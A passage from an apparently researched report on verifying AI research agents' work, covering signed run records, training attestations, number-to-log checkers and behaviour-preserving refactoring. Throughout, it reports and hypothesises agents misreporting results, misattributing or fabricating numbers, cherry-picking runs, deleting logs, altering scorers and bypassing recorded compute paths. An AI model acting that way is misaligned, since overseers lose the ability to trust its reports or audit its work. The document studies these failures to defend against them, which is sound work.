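The most important change is to have the platform, the software that schedules work on the computing cluster, write the record of each run instead of the agent. The agent submits a job with a commit, a configuration and a seed, and the platform fetches the code, starts the run and signs the record. The platform should add each run's first entry to the hash chain when the run starts, before any score exists. If the agent runs the new method ten times, the chain then records all ten runs, including any that crashed, and the agent cannot remove nine of them after seeing the rates. The agent can still report only the lowest rate, but anyone who checks the chain will see the other runs.

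The platform also needs the isolation that was missing at TanStack. Suppose the labelling step stores every label it obtains, to avoid paying twice for the same answer. If an agent's earlier jobs can write to this store, the agent could change labels without touching the scorer. The signed record would correctly list the approved scorer and the right answers, but the rate would still be wrong. Only the scoring service should be able to write to the store.

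The scorer should be signed and read-only. The team signs the tally script and the labelling instructions, and the platform blocks scoring with any other version. When the agent reorganises the tally script, the new version has a different hash and cannot produce a reported rate until somebody approves it. The team then knows that the scorer changed between the two measurements and has a reason to score both models again with one version, although they can't tell from the hash that garbled labels now count as honest.

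A named person then approves the merge, which adds the agent's change to the main version of the code. An invented case in Zhao's paper shows why it matters how this approval is recorded. A firm claims that a person approves every email its agent sends outside the firm. The agent's log for one email contains a confirmation from the chat window, but the server that issues permissions has no approval for that recipient and attachment. The policy behind the firm's claim requires an approval from the server, so if the server's log is complete, this one email contradicts the claim. Similarly, an agent's note that a researcher approved the new scorer is not an approval. The system that hosts the code should record the decision under the researcher's own login and attach it to a specific commit. If the agent edits the code afterwards, the researcher has to approve it again.

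One approver is not enough for the top level of SLSA's source track. SLSA counts only humans as trusted persons, so a change written by an agent would need two human reviewers. The specification allows exceptions for a "trusted robot", such as a program that routinely updates software libraries, as long as no single person can influence its identity or code alone. A research agent would hardly qualify if one researcher can rewrite its instructions. Requiring two reviewers for every edit would use up much of the time that agents save, so it seems better to reserve this rule for the scorer, the held-out tests and the recording software, and let the agent change its training code freely.

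Deletion needs its own permissions, so that no single party can both carry out an action and remove the evidence of it. Security engineers call this separation of duties. SLSA permits removing anything from a repository's history only for legal or privacy reasons, and recommends that it require an administrator and a second trusted person. An alignment team also has to free disk space, so a storage service could delete old weights under a fixed rule while keeping their hashes, the records of their runs and an entry for each deletion. The research agent would not have permission to delete any of these.

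Some steps happen outside the team's platform. If a provider hosts the labelling model, the agent could have the same answers labelled three times and keep the most favourable labels. *Notarized Agents* proposes that the service receiving an agent's request sign a receipt for it, which the agent and its operator cannot forge. Receipts from the provider would show all three rounds. The scheme works only if providers agree to issue receipts.

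### Signing models and attesting training

Trained weights need signatures more than most files do, because nobody can tell by reading them how they were made. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that signs models of any format and size, which a working group of the Open Source Security Foundation released in April 2025. Users can sign through Sigstore or with their own keys (OpenSSF). In the deception experiment, a signature would let a reviewer confirm that the model on hand is the one the team signed, but it would not record the data or method that produced the model. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from CoSAI, an industry coalition on AI security, treats signing as a step towards tamper-proof records of a model's metadata.

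*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) proposes in-toto attestations, signed through Sigstore, that tie a model's hash to the versions of its data, code and libraries, its settings, seeds and hardware, and a checksum of the training log. These details cover most of the training half of a minimum record for one run. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a working prototype in which an engineer submits a training job and verifiers later check the hashes and signatures recorded during training. The prototype signs everything with a single key that the platform manages, so anyone who obtained that key could forge the record of any experiment.

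Reproducible builds are harder to carry over to training. Two honest runs with different seeds end with different weights, and rounding differences in the hardware can separate even two runs with the same seed. Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, avoid this problem by repeating only short segments of a run:

1. The trainer posts a full plan of the run to a tamper-evident ledger before training under it.
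2. During training, the trainer saves the state of the model at the start of each segment, the batches of data it used, and the weights at the end.
3. After each pass through the data, the trainer posts one hash that covers all the segments in that pass. This hash is the root of a Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs until only one is left. The trainer can later prove that any single segment belonged to the set without handing over the others.
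4. A random draw then picks some segments. The verifier reruns each from its saved start and checks that it ends close to the saved end.

The verifier has to draw segments after the trainer has posted the hashes, since otherwise a dishonest trainer could do the real computation only for the segments that will be checked. If a fraction s of the segments is fabricated and the verifier draws k segments, the chance of catching at least one fabricated segment is at least 1 − (1 − s)ᵏ. Ten draws catch a run with a fifth of its segments fabricated about 89% of the time, but only about 10% of the time if 1% are fabricated. Spot checks are therefore much better at detecting an invented run than a few altered steps.

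Nguyen and colleagues tested the method on 2,700 runs of three small networks and wrongly rejected at most 4.4% of the honest ones. They also tried a less computationally demanding check that uses only statistics of the training process, but it could not detect fabricated runs that replayed statistics from genuine training. The networks had 100,000 to 500,000 parameters, thousands of times fewer than a language model with a few billion. Verification took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computation as training the model again, mostly because the verifier also trained a reference model. Caution is also warranted because researchers found ways to fool proof-of-learning, an earlier scheme based on the same idea, with less computation than honest training requires.

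By design, SciCheck does not cover what the trainer tried before posting a plan. An agent could test ten training methods privately, post a plan for only the most successful one, and pass every check. A platform that records every job is more useful against selective reporting than a proof that one chosen run was genuine.

### Proofs for outsiders

A company may be unwilling to give outsiders the weights, prompts or training data behind a safety result. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes running safety benchmarks inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that encrypts its memory and can sign a statement of which code it has loaded. The model's owner and the auditor load the model, the audit code and the test data, and the system publishes the attested result to a public registry. The company could then show an outsider that a particular scorer gave a particular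 model 28%, without the company revealing its weights or the auditor revealing the prompts.

Training is harder to cover. *Atlas* (2025) uses trusted hardware to track the history of machine learning models, but it leaves coordination between many protected machines to future work, and large models train on many machines at once. Other work uses cryptography. *Training Witnesses* (2026) presents a system that lets the public check, with little computation, what data went into a model without repeating the training or learning its details. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) uses zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. Either approach might let a company prove that its deception prompts were absent from the training data, if it could define "absent" precisely enough to cover paraphrased prompts, which would have different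 hashes.

### Valid signatures on wrong findings

A signature shows who made a statement and that nobody has changed it since. The statement may still be false, or true but misleading. If a researcher approves the reorganised tally script without noticing the new rule for garbled labels, the platform will run it and sign a record of 1,400 deceptive answers. Every attestation will be accurate, but the reported improvement will be an artefact of the new rule.

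A poorly designed experiment can also pass attestation. The team might train five models by each method, sign the scorer and publish every hash, but test on prompts so similar to the training examples that the models have merely learned to recognise them. Another team could learn from the attestations exactly which prompts were used, but not that they were the wrong ones.

A platform also cannot attest to work that never reaches it. If the agent can start jobs on a researcher's workstation, it can try a method there and submit only the successful version. Zhao lists this among the things no one can establish from a log, because an action may bypass every recorded path. The team can reduce this risk by blocking other routes to computing power and comparing the platform's list of runs with the hours the machines were busy.

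According to SLSA, its stricter build levels still require trust, but they move it from individual developers to the people who control the platform. In an AI company, those people may rely on agents too. Claude writes most of Anthropic's code, so it has probably written part of the software that records what Claude does. The recording software therefore needs stricter review than the experiments it records, and the agents that run the experiments should not be able to change it. SLSA has also drafted a track for the build environment (SLSA's *Current activities*) that would require platforms to provide evidence from the hardware that nobody had tampered with their core components.

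A company that controls the platform, the keys and the publication of results could sign a false record from the start. SLSA does not cover organisations that intentionally produce malicious software, and the same gap applies to a company that wants a favourable safety result. Giving the latest hash to an outside assessor every day would prevent the company from rewriting old entries, but it would not stop the company from adding false ones. To check new entries, the assessor needs evidence that the company did not write, such as receipts from an outside provider or the assessor's own run of the scorer on the signed weights.

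The wording of a claim determines whether such evidence can settle it. According to Zhao, a claim about an agent can be audited only if it specifies the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. "We reported all our runs" does not meet this standard. "The report lists every run of the new method that the cluster started between June 1 and June 5" comes much closer, provided the team also names the log that will be used to check it and who keeps that log. One unlisted run would contradict the claim. If the cluster's log for June 3 were missing and no unlisted run had turned up elsewhere, the claim would be undecidable, even if valid signatures covered the other four days.

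## Whether a reported number comes from the run it describes

A reviewer can rely on signed records, but still has to compare the report with them. In the deception experiment, this means checking whether the 28% in the text came from the runs the text describes. Four problems can turn up.

| Problem | Example | What the reviewer finds in the records |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | The agent made up the 28% | No run that produced the number |
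| Misattribution | The agent reports one seed's 28% as the average of five | The number, but for a different experiment, metric or run |
| Mismatch between paper and code | The report describes five runs per method, but the agent ran three | An experiment that differs from the description |
| Uncheckable claim | The agent deleted the saved answers and the log | Too little to decide either way |

These problems are worth separating because they call for different remedies, though some of them overlap. An agent that presents an average over three runs as an average over five has both misattributed a real number and misdescribed the experiment. A claim that can't be checked may still be true. If a number appears nowhere in the files, the agent may have invented it, or may have calculated it while writing without saving the calculation.

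### How often agents' papers fail

The most detailed measurements come from sciences other than alignment. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked ten scientists, most of whom work or have worked at US national laboratories, to propose follow-ups to their own papers. This produced 15 open problems in fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science. Nine AI agents each attempted all 15 problems and submitted a paper with its code and logs for each one, for a total of 135 submissions. The agents had no time limit, and their instructions listed every requirement for the work, including that numbers in the paper must trace to a log entry.

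An AI judge running on GPT-6-Astra graded each submission four times against a checklist. By majority verdict, 114 submissions failed the integrity part, and none met all the conditions for integrity, completeness and scientific quality. In 90 of these failures, the paper did not match its code. In 85, reported numbers contradicted the recorded evidence, and in 68, the agent claimed to have completed work it had not done. Many submissions had several of these faults. Only two presented hard-coded numbers, written directly into the program, as computed results.

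GPT-6-Astra passed the integrity check on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6-Sol on six and Claude Opus 5.5 on four. The other six agents never passed. A single failed item on the checklist failed the whole paper. If passing 90% of the items had been enough, GPT-6-Astra would have passed on 13 papers and GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 on nine each, but the other six agents would still have passed on none.

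Lee and colleagues read the full records of 64 submissions and found that agents had also accepted weak checks of their own work in 58 of them. Claude Fable 5, for instance, planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two settings, but its launch script included them at only one. The agent then built a completion check from the script's list of runs, so the check reported 41 of 41 runs finished although four planned runs had never started. Comparing the finished runs with the original plan would have shown that the four were missing.

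These results depend on an AI judge that ran on the same model as the best-scoring agent. When the scientists read some of the papers, the judge agreed with all 41 of their judgments about whether a paper had met its goal. But nobody asked the scientists whether the numbers matched the logs, so this agreement is little evidence for the integrity verdicts. The judge was fairly consistent, changing its integrity verdict between gradings for only 11 of the 135 submissions, but it could still be consistently too strict or too lenient.

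Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, tested this by having a second judge, Claude Opus 5.5, regrade 30 of the submissions. It passed 12 on integrity, whereas GPT-6-Astra had passed six. The two judges reached the same verdict on 22. Both found the fewest integrity faults in work by OpenAI's agents, more in work by Anthropic's, and the most in work by open-weight models, so favouritism by an OpenAI judge probably doesn't explain the order. Claude Opus 5.5 was most lenient towards Anthropic's agents, but in a sample of 30 that could be chance. The judges also ran in different software with different access to files, and nobody determined which was right where they disagreed. The order of the three groups is therefore better supported than the total of 114 failures.

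### Invented numbers and misplaced ones

*MLR-Bench* (2025), an earlier benchmark of open-ended machine learning research, told agents not to "generate any fake data". According to Lee and colleagues, about 80% of its coding-agent tasks still ended in fabricated or invalidated results, but that figure does not separate results that agents made up from results that were unusable for other reasons.

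To find which kind of failure was more common in *Into the Unknown*, Alfaqeeh and colleagues went through all 540 of the official judge's gradings item by item. Items that compared the paper with the work failed most often. The described method did not match the code in 52% of the relevant items, and numbers did not trace to their source in 38%. Items meant to catch overt cheating, such as hard-coded values, almost never failed. A typical mismatch was a paper that described 400 passes through the training data when the logs showed 320, or ten seeds when the agent had run nine. Longer runs had lower integrity scores because the agents that ran longest were also less reliable. For any given agent, longer runs were not noticeably worse.

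One member of the team then labelled 256 numbers from 18 submissions by hand, without seeing any automated verdict. Of these, 45 were settings or extraction errors, which left 211 real claims. The annotator traced 158 of them to a recorded result for the quantity the paper described. Another 47 appeared in the agent's files, but not as results for that quantity, and six did not appear in any usable form. The 47 made up 89% of the 53 unsupported numbers, or 81% after correcting for the sample's overrepresentation of easily traceable numbers. A second annotator, also on the team, independently labelled 48 of the claims. The two agreed on 45, after the first had corrected four labels that broke the written rules.

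The misplaced numbers included:

- a score of 0.9992 for the proposed method, which the files gave for the baseline it was competing with;
- an average error over three seeds, which was one seed's result;
- an error of 0.045, which was the standard deviation from a different run;
- a multiplier of 1.57, which matched only a line recording that a step had taken 1.57 seconds.

The match with the timing line could easily be a coincidence, since chance matches are common in files this large. Alfaqeeh and colleagues tested this by changing the last digits of real claims so that the values were certainly wrong, and about 88% of the altered values still matched something in the agent's files. An invented number would therefore often have been counted as misplaced too. The altered values were close to real results, so they may match more often than invented ones would, but the four-in-five figure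 alone cannot rule out widespread fabrication. The specific values that the numbers matched are better evidence, because chance does not easily explain why a paper's average is exactly one seed's result on the same measure.

The six numbers without a source do not prove fabrication either, because some came from earlier publications and agents seem to have calculated others while writing. The evidence supports misattribution as a major cause of unsupported numbers in this benchmark, but it doesn't reliably show how often agents fabricate them. Alignment experiments may also differ from the benchmark, because a deception rate often comes from a simple count, whereas many of the benchmark's papers contained dozens of similar physical measurements that an agent could confuse.

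### A checker that uses context

The obvious automated test is to search the agent's files for each reported number. This cannot detect a misplaced number, because the number is there. In the labelled samples, a plain search accepted 87–95% of the unsupported claims. Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a checker that also asks whether the matching entry describes the same quantity as the paper. It uses fixed rules and no AI model, so it always gives the same answer on the same files. It works in five steps:

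1. **Collect claims and evidence.** The checker extracts every number with a decimal point, percent sign or exponent and at least two significant digits. It stores the words around each one, or the row, column and caption if the number is in a table. It then lists the numbers in result files and logs, with their labels and file paths. The agent's paper, code and notes do not count as evidence.
2. **Match values.** An entry matches if it rounds to the claim at the precision in the paper. For percentages, the checker also tries the entry multiplied by 100, so 0.28 matches 28%.
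3. **Score the context.** The checker ignores bulk data, such as very long lists, and measures how many words each remaining match shares with the claim. It keeps the highest score.
4. **Try decoys.** It changes the claimed value slightly in ten ways, leaves the surrounding words alone, and repeats the matching and scoring for each.
5. **Give a verdict.** It certifies the claim if the score is at least 0.12 and higher than every decoy's. If no entry matches, the claim is "untraced". Otherwise it is "unattributed".

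If C is the set of meaningful words around the claim and E is the set around the entry, the context score is

s = |C ∩ E| / (√|C ∪ E| × √|C|)

The numerator counts the shared words. The denominator grows with the number of different words across both sets, so an entry with a long, generic description does not score well against everything. Suppose the report reads "the new method lowers the deception rate to 28%", and C contains *new*, *method*, *lowers*, *deception* and *rate*. An entry labelled "new_method/deception_rate" shares four of the five different words in the two sets, so it scores 4 / (√5 × √5), or 0.8. An entry labelled "old_method/deception_rate" shares three of six, so it scores 3 / (√6 × √5), or about 0.55.

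If both entries contain 28%, the checker picks the correct one. But if only the old method's results contain 28%, their score of 0.55 is still far above the threshold, and the checker could approve the wrong attribution. Context scores are better at rejecting unrelated entries than at distinguishing two that differ by one decisive word.

The decoys guard against chance matches. For a claim of 28%, they are 18%, 20%, 22%, 24%, 26%, 30%, 32%, 34%, 36% and 38%. The checker calculates

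p = (1 + number of decoys that score at least as high as the claim) / 11

and requires p to be at most 0.1. With no such decoy, p is 1/11, or about 0.09. A single one raises it to 2/11, or about 0.18, and the claim fails.

For example, one paper in the benchmark reported that half-chain entropy rose to 0.8749 bits. Two entries in the agent's files matched this number. The better match was labeled "half_chain_entropy_bits" and had the value 0.87487, which rounds to 0.8749. Its context score was 0.38, higher than the score of any of the decoys, which ranged from 0.8739 to 0.8759. The checker certified the claim, and the annotator also judged it traceable.

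Another paper gave 0.1000 as the result of a model that worked on raw sensor readings. This value matched 24 entries, so a plain search would have accepted it. The entry with the most similar context was a setting in a training configuration, not a result. It scored 0.11, just below the threshold of 0.12, so the checker left the claim unattributed. The annotator agreed that the number came from the wrong source. The researchers had fixed the threshold before anyone labelled a claim, so they did not choose it to get this case right.

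### How far to trust the verdicts

Of the 85 claims the checker certified across all the labelled data, 78 were traceable, a precision of 92% (95% confidence interval 84% to 97%). On submissions the researchers had set aside until the rules were final, it was right on 27 of 29. The trade-off is low coverage, since the checker certified only about 23% of all real claims.

The context score and the decoys protect against different errors. Adding the context score to value matching raised precision from 77% to 92%. The decoys did not improve precision on the labelled claims, but they cut the share of deliberately wrong values that the checker certified from 18.9% to 1.3%. A team worried about invented numbers should keep the decoy test, even though it also rejects some genuine claims.

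Alfaqeeh and colleagues also tried Claude Opus 5.5 as a verifier. For each claim, it received the annotators' written guide, the passage from the paper and the three best-matching entries. On 129 claims that nobody had used to tune any of the methods, the results were:

| Method | Claims accepted | Traceable among those accepted | Share of all traceable claims found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for the value | 127 | 94 (74%) | 100% |
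| Checker | 57 | 51 (89%) | 54% |
| AI verifier | 102 | 91 (89%) | 97% |
| Checker and AI verifier both accept | 52 | 51 (98%) | 54% |

The AI verifier found far more of the traceable claims than the checker at the same precision, but it was worse at rejecting unsupported ones. Across the full labelled set, it accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported numbers, while the checker accepted seven. All 19 were misplaced numbers, the errors reviewers most need help with. The verifier also relied on the checker to find the entries it read. It makes sense to run the checker first, use the AI verifier to sort the claims the checker can't certify, and have a person review the claims that matter most.

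The researchers then ran the checker on 99 submissions, which contained 14,577 claims, or almost 150 per paper. On average, it certified 76% of GPT-6-Astra's claims and 63% of GPT-5.6-Sol's, but only 8–17% for each of the other seven agents. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 14%, although the official judge had rated its integrity highly. The judge's checklist for each paper had only two or three items about tracing numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues hypothesize that Claude Opus 5.5 reports its headline numbers correctly but is less careful with the others. A safety report could have the same weakness if its reviewers check the deception rate but not the error bars.

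### Why "not verified" does not mean "false"

The checker did not certify 126 of the labelled claims, but 80 of those were traceable, so a reader who treated every uncertified number as false would have been wrong in most cases. A failed check is still weak evidence against a claim, enough to justify a closer look but not an accusation. In the labelled data, 37% of the real claims that the checker did not certify were unsupported, compared with 25% of all real claims.

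Of 37 traceable claims that the checker missed, 13 scored just below the threshold, often because the sentence contained several numbers and the words about one weakened the match for another. For six, neighbouring decoys matched equally well, which happens when an experiment produces many similar results. For the other 18, the checker ranked a wrong entry above the right one, such as a log line with a generic label.

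The decoy problem would affect the deception experiment. Suppose the agent trains ten models by the new method and saves each rate under nearly the same label. If one rate is 28% and another is 30%, the decoy value of 30% matches an entry whose context fits the claim equally well, so the checker does not certify the correct 28%. The agent could help by reporting more digits and including each model's seed in both the entry's label and the text.

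Some claims also can't be checked because the evidence is missing. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* found that 83% of 24 working systems released their code, but only 38% released the seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run. In *Into the Unknown*, 128 of the 135 submissions lacked adequate files or records, such as training logs for each seed, even though the instructions required them. A reviewer should report such claims as uncheckable, but a team can reasonably refuse to rely on them, particularly if the agent knew which records to keep.

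### Storing each claim with its evidence

Tracing claims would be easier if agents linked each one to its evidence while they worked. Yin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents*, propose giving each claim its own record, which contains the claim's wording, the files it relies on and, where possible, the exact field and value the agent read. A program or a person then adds a verdict, such as "supported", "contradicted" or "needs human review". If new evidence refutes the claim, the system adds another verdict and keeps the old one.

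In an example from Yin and colleagues, an agent credits a new method with a gain of 4.2 percentage points in accuracy, but the experiment log records a smaller gain or none. An ordinary log might contain hundreds of model and tool calls, and a reviewer would have to find the claim in one call and the measurement in another. With claim records, the reviewer can list every claim marked "unsupported" and see the claimed and recorded values together. PROV records only what a sentence derives from, so claim records store separately whether the data support it. Yin and colleagues have not tested the design, and they note that a claim record does not guarantee that the claim is true.

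*ScientistOne* (2026) similarly requires every claim to trace through recorded steps to a grounding source. It pairs a research agent designed to meet this requirement with an audit that can check the output of other systems. *From Prose to Properties* (2026) presents ARATest, which attaches an executable test to a claim. ARATest builds on an existing format that stores each claim with the conditions under which it holds and the findings that would disprove it. For the deception experiment, such a test might check that each method has five finished runs and recompute both averages from the saved labels. It would fail if the agent had reported a single run as the average.

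To judge how well such links work, Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *From Fluent to Verifiable*, suggest four measures:

- provenance coverage, the share of claims that have a complete path to a source;
- provenance soundness, the share of cited sources that actually support their claim;
- contradiction transparency, the share of conflicts in the evidence that the report discloses;
- audit effort, the average time an expert needs to verify a claim.

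Suppose a report makes ten claims, nine have a link to a result file, and three of those links lead to the wrong run. Coverage is 90%, but soundness is only 67%. A team that measured coverage alone would reward an agent for attaching any link, even a wrong one. Rasheed and colleagues illustrate the measures with an invented example and do not test them on working agents. They designed the measures mainly for reports that draw on published literature, where deciding whether a source supports a claim is often harder than comparing two numbers.

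Inserting numbers into the text directly from result files, as Alfaqeeh and colleagues recommend, would prevent typing errors and stale values. It would not prevent every misattribution, because an agent that picks the wrong field will still insert the wrong number. Agents in the benchmark already often inserted computed values automatically.

### Checking the paper against its code

A number can come from the right run even if that run didn't do what the paper describes. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Text*, built a tool called ReAgent to look for this. It extracts the claims from a report, finds the code that should implement them and compares the two. It then runs the experiments, making only small repairs such as correcting a file path, and compares the results with the reported ones.

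The test covered 188 machine learning projects by AutoSOTA, an automated research system that tries to improve on published results. A reliable check was impossible for 92 of them, usually because data or trained weights were unavailable. A manual audit of the other 96 found 28 in which the report and the code disagreed. The most common problem, found in ten projects, was a method that worked differently from its description. In seven, test data or correct answers had leaked into training or tuning.

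Rerunning the code was not enough to find these problems. It reproduced the reported numbers in 33 projects, but in eight of those the code did not match the report. Comparing the code with the report exposed seven of the eight mismatches. In one project, the report credited an improvement to a particular kind of added feature, but the code used another technique, so rerunning it would have confirmed the number without revealing the mismatch.

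ReAgent also distinguishes results that contradict a report from checks it could not complete. One report gave an image-quality score of 32.24, but the tool could reproduce only 30.66. The file meant to hold the model's weights contained a web page, so the tool could not run the whole experiment. It recorded the result as "blocked" instead of counting the gap against the report.

ReAgent correctly judged whether the code matched the report for 78% of the projects, a modest improvement over the 71% that a tool would get right by declaring every project consistent. The published accuracy and recall imply that ReAgent flagged 39 projects, of which 23 had real inconsistencies and 16 did not. A person should therefore check the code when such a tool flags a project, rather than treat the flag as proof. All the projects came from one system that worked on machine learning benchmarks, so the rates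 may differ for alignment research.

### Blocking claims until evidence exists

*Evidence-Bound Autonomous Research (EviBound)* (Chen, 2025) describes a system that keeps a result out of the report until the agent has produced evidence for it. Before an experiment starts, an approval gate checks a contract that lists the run's identifier, the files it must produce and the measurements it must record. Three AI agents have to approve the contract, and the gate rejects placeholders such as "TBD". After the experiment, a verification gate checks the tracker MLflow to confirm that the run exists, that it finished and that all the files are there. If the contract gives a permitted range for a measurement, the gate also checks that the measurement falls within it.

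Chen tried three versions on eight small tasks with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much older model than those in *Into the Unknown*. With no gates, the agent reported success on all eight tasks but had verifiable evidence for none. Chen counted two false claims with only the verification gate and none with both gates. The approval gate blocked one task, and the full system verified the other seven. The two gates and the retries added about 8% to the running time.

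These results are weaker than they look. The version without gates did not require the agent to log its runs, so some of its eight "false" claims may describe work that the agent did but never recorded. According to Chen's own account of the two failures in the version with one gate, the verification gate blocked both claims. The approval gate therefore prevented wasted experiments, but the test did not show that it stopped any additional false claims. Chen also ran each task only once per version, and the tables are inconsistent about whether the version with one gate verified five tasks or six.

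The gates confirm that a run exists but don't check whether the report describes it correctly. If the contract allows any deception rate from 0 to 100%, the agent can cite a finished run with a rate of 30% and write 28% in the text. The agent could also log an invented rate, unless the platform records the measurements itself. A gate like this is still an easy way to stop claims about runs that crashed or never started. A team would also need something like the context checker to compare the text with the runs that passed.

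### What a traceable number leaves unproved

A paper can report a number accurately and still draw a false conclusion from it. Rasheed and colleagues recount a case from an independent evaluation of The AI Scientist, an early system for automated research. The agent was supposed to reduce the computation needed to train a model without losing accuracy. Accuracy rose, but training took 23% more operations and 18% more time. The resulting paper still claimed improved training efficiency, with accuracy as its main evidence. A checker could confirm the accuracy figure without noticing that it did not measure efficiency.

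The 28% in the deception experiment could also pass every check on its source, because the reorganised tally script did produce it. The sentence "one run reached 28%" could pass them too, even if the agent chose that run because its figure was the lowest of ten.

A claim that deception fell from 30% to 28% needs a test that checks whether both rates come from the same prompts, the same number of runs and the same version of the tally script. Checking each rate separately can't show that they are comparable. This claim would fail the test because its two rates come from different versions of the script.

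## Refactoring code without changing the experiment

Good records can show afterwards that an agent reorganised the tally script between two measurements, but checking the new code before anyone measures anything with it takes less work. *RefactorPlatform* (2026) quotes a 1999 book by Fowler and colleagues, which says that refactoring must not alter a program's "external behavior". In research code, it is hard to decide what counts as external behaviour and then to get evidence that it hasn't changed.

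### What has to stay the same

"External behaviour" is well defined only once someone has stated which inputs and outputs matter. Refactoring an old program f into a new program g preserves behaviour if f(x) and g(x) agree on every stated output for every x in X, the set of inputs the program may receive. For the tally script, X should contain every possible list of labels, including garbled ones, and the outputs are the verdict on each answer and the total. The wording of progress messages can change unless another program reads them.

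In *Detecting Behavioral Changes in Python Refactoring Implementations with Foundation Models*, Oliveira, Ribeiro and Gheyi (2026) treat a program's timing as part of its behaviour, along with its outputs, the errors it raises and any state visible from outside. Timing can affect a deception rate if the configuration ends training after six hours instead of after a fixed number of steps, because faster code then trains the model for more steps.

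An agent may mix refactoring with bug fixes, optimisations and changed defaults, which need different treatment. A bug fix alters outputs on purpose. If the old script wrongly counted garbled labels as deceptive, the agent should correct it, but the team then has to score the old model again. Optimising aims at speed, which is a separate goal from preserving behaviour. Across the 60 tasks in *FrontierRefactor* (2026), how often agents preserved behaviour on a task was almost uncorrelated with how often they made the code faster, and 19.3% of their submissions ran slower than the original. A changed default affects only runs whose configuration omits the setting, so it changes the results of some experiments but not others.

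A refactoring and a bug fix belong in separate commits. A reviewer can then expect the refactoring to leave the outputs identical and the bug fix to change them as predicted.

### Hard cases in research code

Suppose an agent replaces a hand-written shuffle of the training data with a library function. The same seed now gives a different order, so training ends with different weights and a slightly different deception rate. If both shuffles are fair, the spread of rates over many seeds stays the same. A team can accept this change if it doesn't need to reproduce its old runs exactly. It should not accept the change if the program shuffles the data before setting aside the test prompts, because the two versions would then be tested on different prompts.

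Moving the labelling instructions into a shared template can add a blank line or drop a space, and the labelling model may then judge some answers differently. The text sent to a model is an output of the code, even if no person sees it, so it should match character for character before and after the refactor. A program can check this without calling the model.

Catching an exception can make a script look more robust while removing data from the experiment. The old script might stop with an error when the labelling model refuses to judge an answer, and the agent might make it skip that answer and carry on. If the new version skips 100 deceptive answers, the measured rate of deception falls from 30% (1,500 of 5,000) to 28.6% (1,400 of 4,900). This is not a refactoring under the definition Oliveira and colleagues use, because the error was part of the script's behaviour. Comparing the number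 of verdicts with the number of answers would reveal the missing data.

When an agent upgrades a library, the only line it edits may be the one that contains the version number. The new version may still have a different default setting or round numbers differently. The team's code and its libraries must therefore behave the same together as they did before, and a reviewer who reads only the edited lines will miss a change in that behaviour.

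Merging two scoring functions is risky because they can look like wasteful duplication while handling some cases differently. For example, a deception experiment might count garbled labels as deceptive, while a flattery experiment excludes them. A merged function with a single rule would change at least one of the experiments. To preserve both, the agent has to keep the difference as an explicit option.

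Conventional refactoring tools, which follow fixed rules, make similar mistakes. Oliveira and colleagues describe a Python class that converted every word it stored into a special type. One method added a single word, and another added several by calling the first repeatedly. The refactoring tool Rope removed the method for adding several words. The program still ran without errors, but it now used Python's built-in method of the same name, which stores words without converting them.

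### How often coding agents change behaviour

Agents routinely refactor code. *Agentic Refactoring* (2025) found that refactoring was an explicit aim of 26.1% of agents' commits in open-source Java projects. Three studies from 2026 measured how often AI models change the code's behaviour when they are supposed to preserve it, but all three used ordinary software rather than research code.

In *SWE Refactor Bench*, Hong, Chi and colleagues (2026) had agents move 20 complete open-source projects, including the database SQLite, to a different language, framework, platform or build tool. The researchers compared each result with outputs recorded from the original project. If everything matched, six other agents spent an hour each looking for remaining differences. In *CodeTaste*, Thillen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) gave agents detailed instructions for 100 large refactorings that human developers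 had already done, then ran each project's tests. In *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings*, Dristi and Dwyer (2026) asked models to simplify or speed up short Python programs, then ran the old and new versions on 1,000 or 2,000 generated inputs. These models answered a single prompt rather than working as agents.

| Task | Sample | Share that failed the check on behaviour |
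|---|---|---|
| Moving a whole project to another technology | 340 completed migrations by eight models | 74% on the recorded outputs, 92% after the search by other agents |
| Large refactorings, on average across 92 files | 100 tasks for each agent | 24% for GPT-5.2, 53% for GPT-5.1 Codex Mini, 57% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Rewriting a short program | 3,538 rewrites by six models | 26% overall, from 19% for GPT-4o to 35% for Codestral |

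The rates depend heavily on the task and on how hard the researchers looked for mismatches. Hong and colleagues set the most demanding tasks and failed a migration for a single mismatch among thousands of checks. One mismatch was a blank project description, which would not matter to an experiment, but others could. For example, one migrated version of a program that reads YAML, a format often used for configuration files, treated a time written with a decimal comma as plain text, whereas the original recognised it as a time.

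Thillen and colleagues were more lenient. They counted a refactoring as a failure only if it did worse on the tests than the original code and the human developers' version did in any of several runs. Because they relied on tests, their figures leave out changes that no test covers. They attribute part of the gap between agents to editing style. GPT-5.2 made targeted edits, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 ran search-and-replace commands across whole projects. GPT-5.2 did better even though it ran the tests less often.

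These rates can't be applied directly to alignment experiments. The models in the studies are older than those available in December 2026, which probably make fewer mistakes. But a research team's code probably has fewer tests than a popular open-source project's, so more of the mistakes would go unnoticed.

### Tests and comparisons

The weakest common check is to run the tests the project already has. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, accepts a refactoring as behaviour-preserving if the new code passes every relevant test that the old code passed, as well as tests hidden from the agent. In the study by Dristi and Dwyer, 202 of the 933 rewrites that changed behaviour still passed every test supplied with the program. These changes were caught no more often in programs with about 21 tests each than in those with three, so adding more tests of the same kind may not help much.

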